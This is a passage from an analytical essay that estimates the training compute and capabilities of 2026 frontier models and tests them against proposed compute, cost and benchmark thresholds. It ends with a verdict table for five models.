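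Estimates based on hardware are lower. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as "Spud" at about 10²⁷ FLOP each. The commenter assumed each company could use 200,000 to 300,000 chips for one three-month training run, at 40% of the chips' top speed. Another commenter doubted that OpenAI's models were large enough to use that much compute.

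GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips give a similar figure. If each chip can perform up to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and averages 40% of that, a run of 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days) would total 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted.

Data centre size gives a further check. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many times the largest site of December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training in a month. At 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, twenty runs a month come to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. The estimates agree fairly well, but all of them describe what the hardware could do, and a developer may have used less.

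| Yearly progress in algorithms since 2020 | Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five years | Hardware estimate for 2026: 10²⁷ FLOP, six years | Trend estimate for 2026: 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10³⁰ |
| Sixfold | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | 4.7 × 10³¹ | 1.5 × 10³² |

Under the newer estimates, the best-funded models of 2026 exceed 10³¹ FLOP if algorithms have improved sixfold a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP reaches that level if the rate is at least 4.6-fold, whereas Grok 4 would have needed more than sevenfold. Threefold is the better-supported rate, and at that rate both 2026 estimates fall below 10³¹ FLOP.

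The new post-training methods could close some of that gap. If they provide a tenfold saving that the threefold rate excludes, the trend estimate rises to 2.4 × 10³¹ and passes the threshold, while the hardware estimate rises to 7 × 10³⁰ and falls just short. But the threefold average probably already includes part of that saving, in which case multiplying by both would count that part twice.

This uncertainty may not matter for much longer. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, enough for a run of 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Seven years of threefold annual progress would make that equivalent to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A developer that used the whole site to train one model would then cross the threshold even at the slower of the two recent rates.

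If the sixfold rate is right, developers have already passed the short-horizon estimate, and the world economy isn't growing ten times as fast. That would be evidence against the estimate but not against Cotra's method, because she gave that anchor a weight of only 20% and her medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, far above every figure in the table.

### What AI could do in 2026

METR's task lengths are the most widely used measure of progress towards automating AI research. In 2026 they grew too long for METR to measure reliably. Its estimate was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

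The tests show that AI can complete many software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. They can't show how close AI is to the automated coder, for which Kokotajlo requires a task length of a year, or about 2,000 hours. METR's measurements stop seven doublings short of that, and the test tasks are neater than most work.

OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This threshold is based on capability and doesn't depend on training cost. But OpenAI set the test, measured performance and judged the result itself. A person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. The threshold also doesn't cover choosing the research question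 or defining the task, which someone still has to do.

That same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. The company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

These two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work. The real gain could be smaller, because Claude's share takes time and experiments have to wait for chips, or larger, if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. On these figures, Cotra's 2022 threshold, at which AI does most of the work in machine-learning research, still seems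 some way off.

Outside AI companies, the results are weaker. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare their work with a professional's. When the index began, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 4.8. This is fast progress, but a customer would still reject about five in six projects. The projects lean towards visual work, which may suit language models less than office work does.

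Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises a November 2026 test in which the institute gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index. One institute's tasks are a small sample, but the result shows that a model can lead all others without reaching the level of a competent employee, and most definitions of transformative AI are about reaching that level.

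One score can also hide very uneven abilities. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a forum post, splits the index into four kinds of ability and compares AI models with people. It finds that the models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though this may mostly reflect how much they can recall. On fluid intelligence, they have probably passed the average person but not the experts. In four of the ten runs, the statistical model settled on a different solution, which shifts the projected dates for overtaking people by months to years.

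### Which rules can outsiders check?

Anyone without access to a developer's records has to estimate the training compute of its models. When Epoch AI searched in 2025 for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it found 33 and couldn't rule out another 22 that it thought were below the threshold.

The training compute of reasoning models is especially hard to estimate. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, Epoch AI used a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumed that the extra training that turned such models into OpenAI's first reasoning models took 1% to 30% of the original compute. A fivefold uncertainty is a serious problem only for models close to the threshold.

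Anyone with access to a model can test what it does without the developer's records, but agreeing on the test is difficult. According to Epoch AI, a single benchmark usually becomes too easy within one to three years. Combining many benchmarks helps, but Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular tests and that scores on its combined index may shift as it adds new models and benchmarks. It also changed the index's statistical method in November 2026. A law that referred to a score of 150 would therefore have to specify which edition of the index it meant.

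The result also depends on the *harness*, the set of tools that a model can use during a test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with its standard one. OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% and the published one 99.99%. Whether Astra meets a 90% threshold would therefore depend on the harness.

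OpenAI called adjustments between a draft and the final version normal, which is true of small corrections. The gap between 63% and 99.9% is more important. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and anyone writing a capability rule has to choose between them. The powerful harness is better for judging what a determined user could do with a model, and the standard harness is better for comparing models.

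Outsiders can check capability more easily than compute, because they can repeat a test with the same model and harness but can't repeat a secret training run, while a regulator with access to company records can check compute more easily. Cost recovery is the hardest for both to check, because it requires dividing a company's revenue and costs among its models.

### Verdicts on five models

The table applies these rules to the models in this section. The score of 140 is an arbitrary capability threshold. The cost of a final run includes the cost of any model the developer built on, so R1's cost includes V3's. GPT-6 Astra's results assume the chip speed above and a price of $2.50 per chip-hour. At those values, 100,000 chips pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days and cost $100 million in about 17 days, so the run's length hardly matters for either rule.

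"Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't allow a verdict.

| Rule | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nearly all remote work to a professional standard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Scores above 140 on Epoch AI's index | Fails | Passes | Unknown: 139.3, range 135.2 to 141.2 | Passes | Passes |
| Took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train | Unknown: estimates on both sides | Unknown: probably less than GPT-4.5 | Fails | Passes | Almost certainly passes |
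| Reaches 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unknown: depends on progress in algorithms |
| Final run cost under $100 million | Probably fails | Unknown | Passes | Fails | Almost certainly fails |
| Whole development cost under $100 million | Fails | Almost certainly fails | Unknown: depends on the share of hardware | Fails | Fails |
| Earned back its training cost | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
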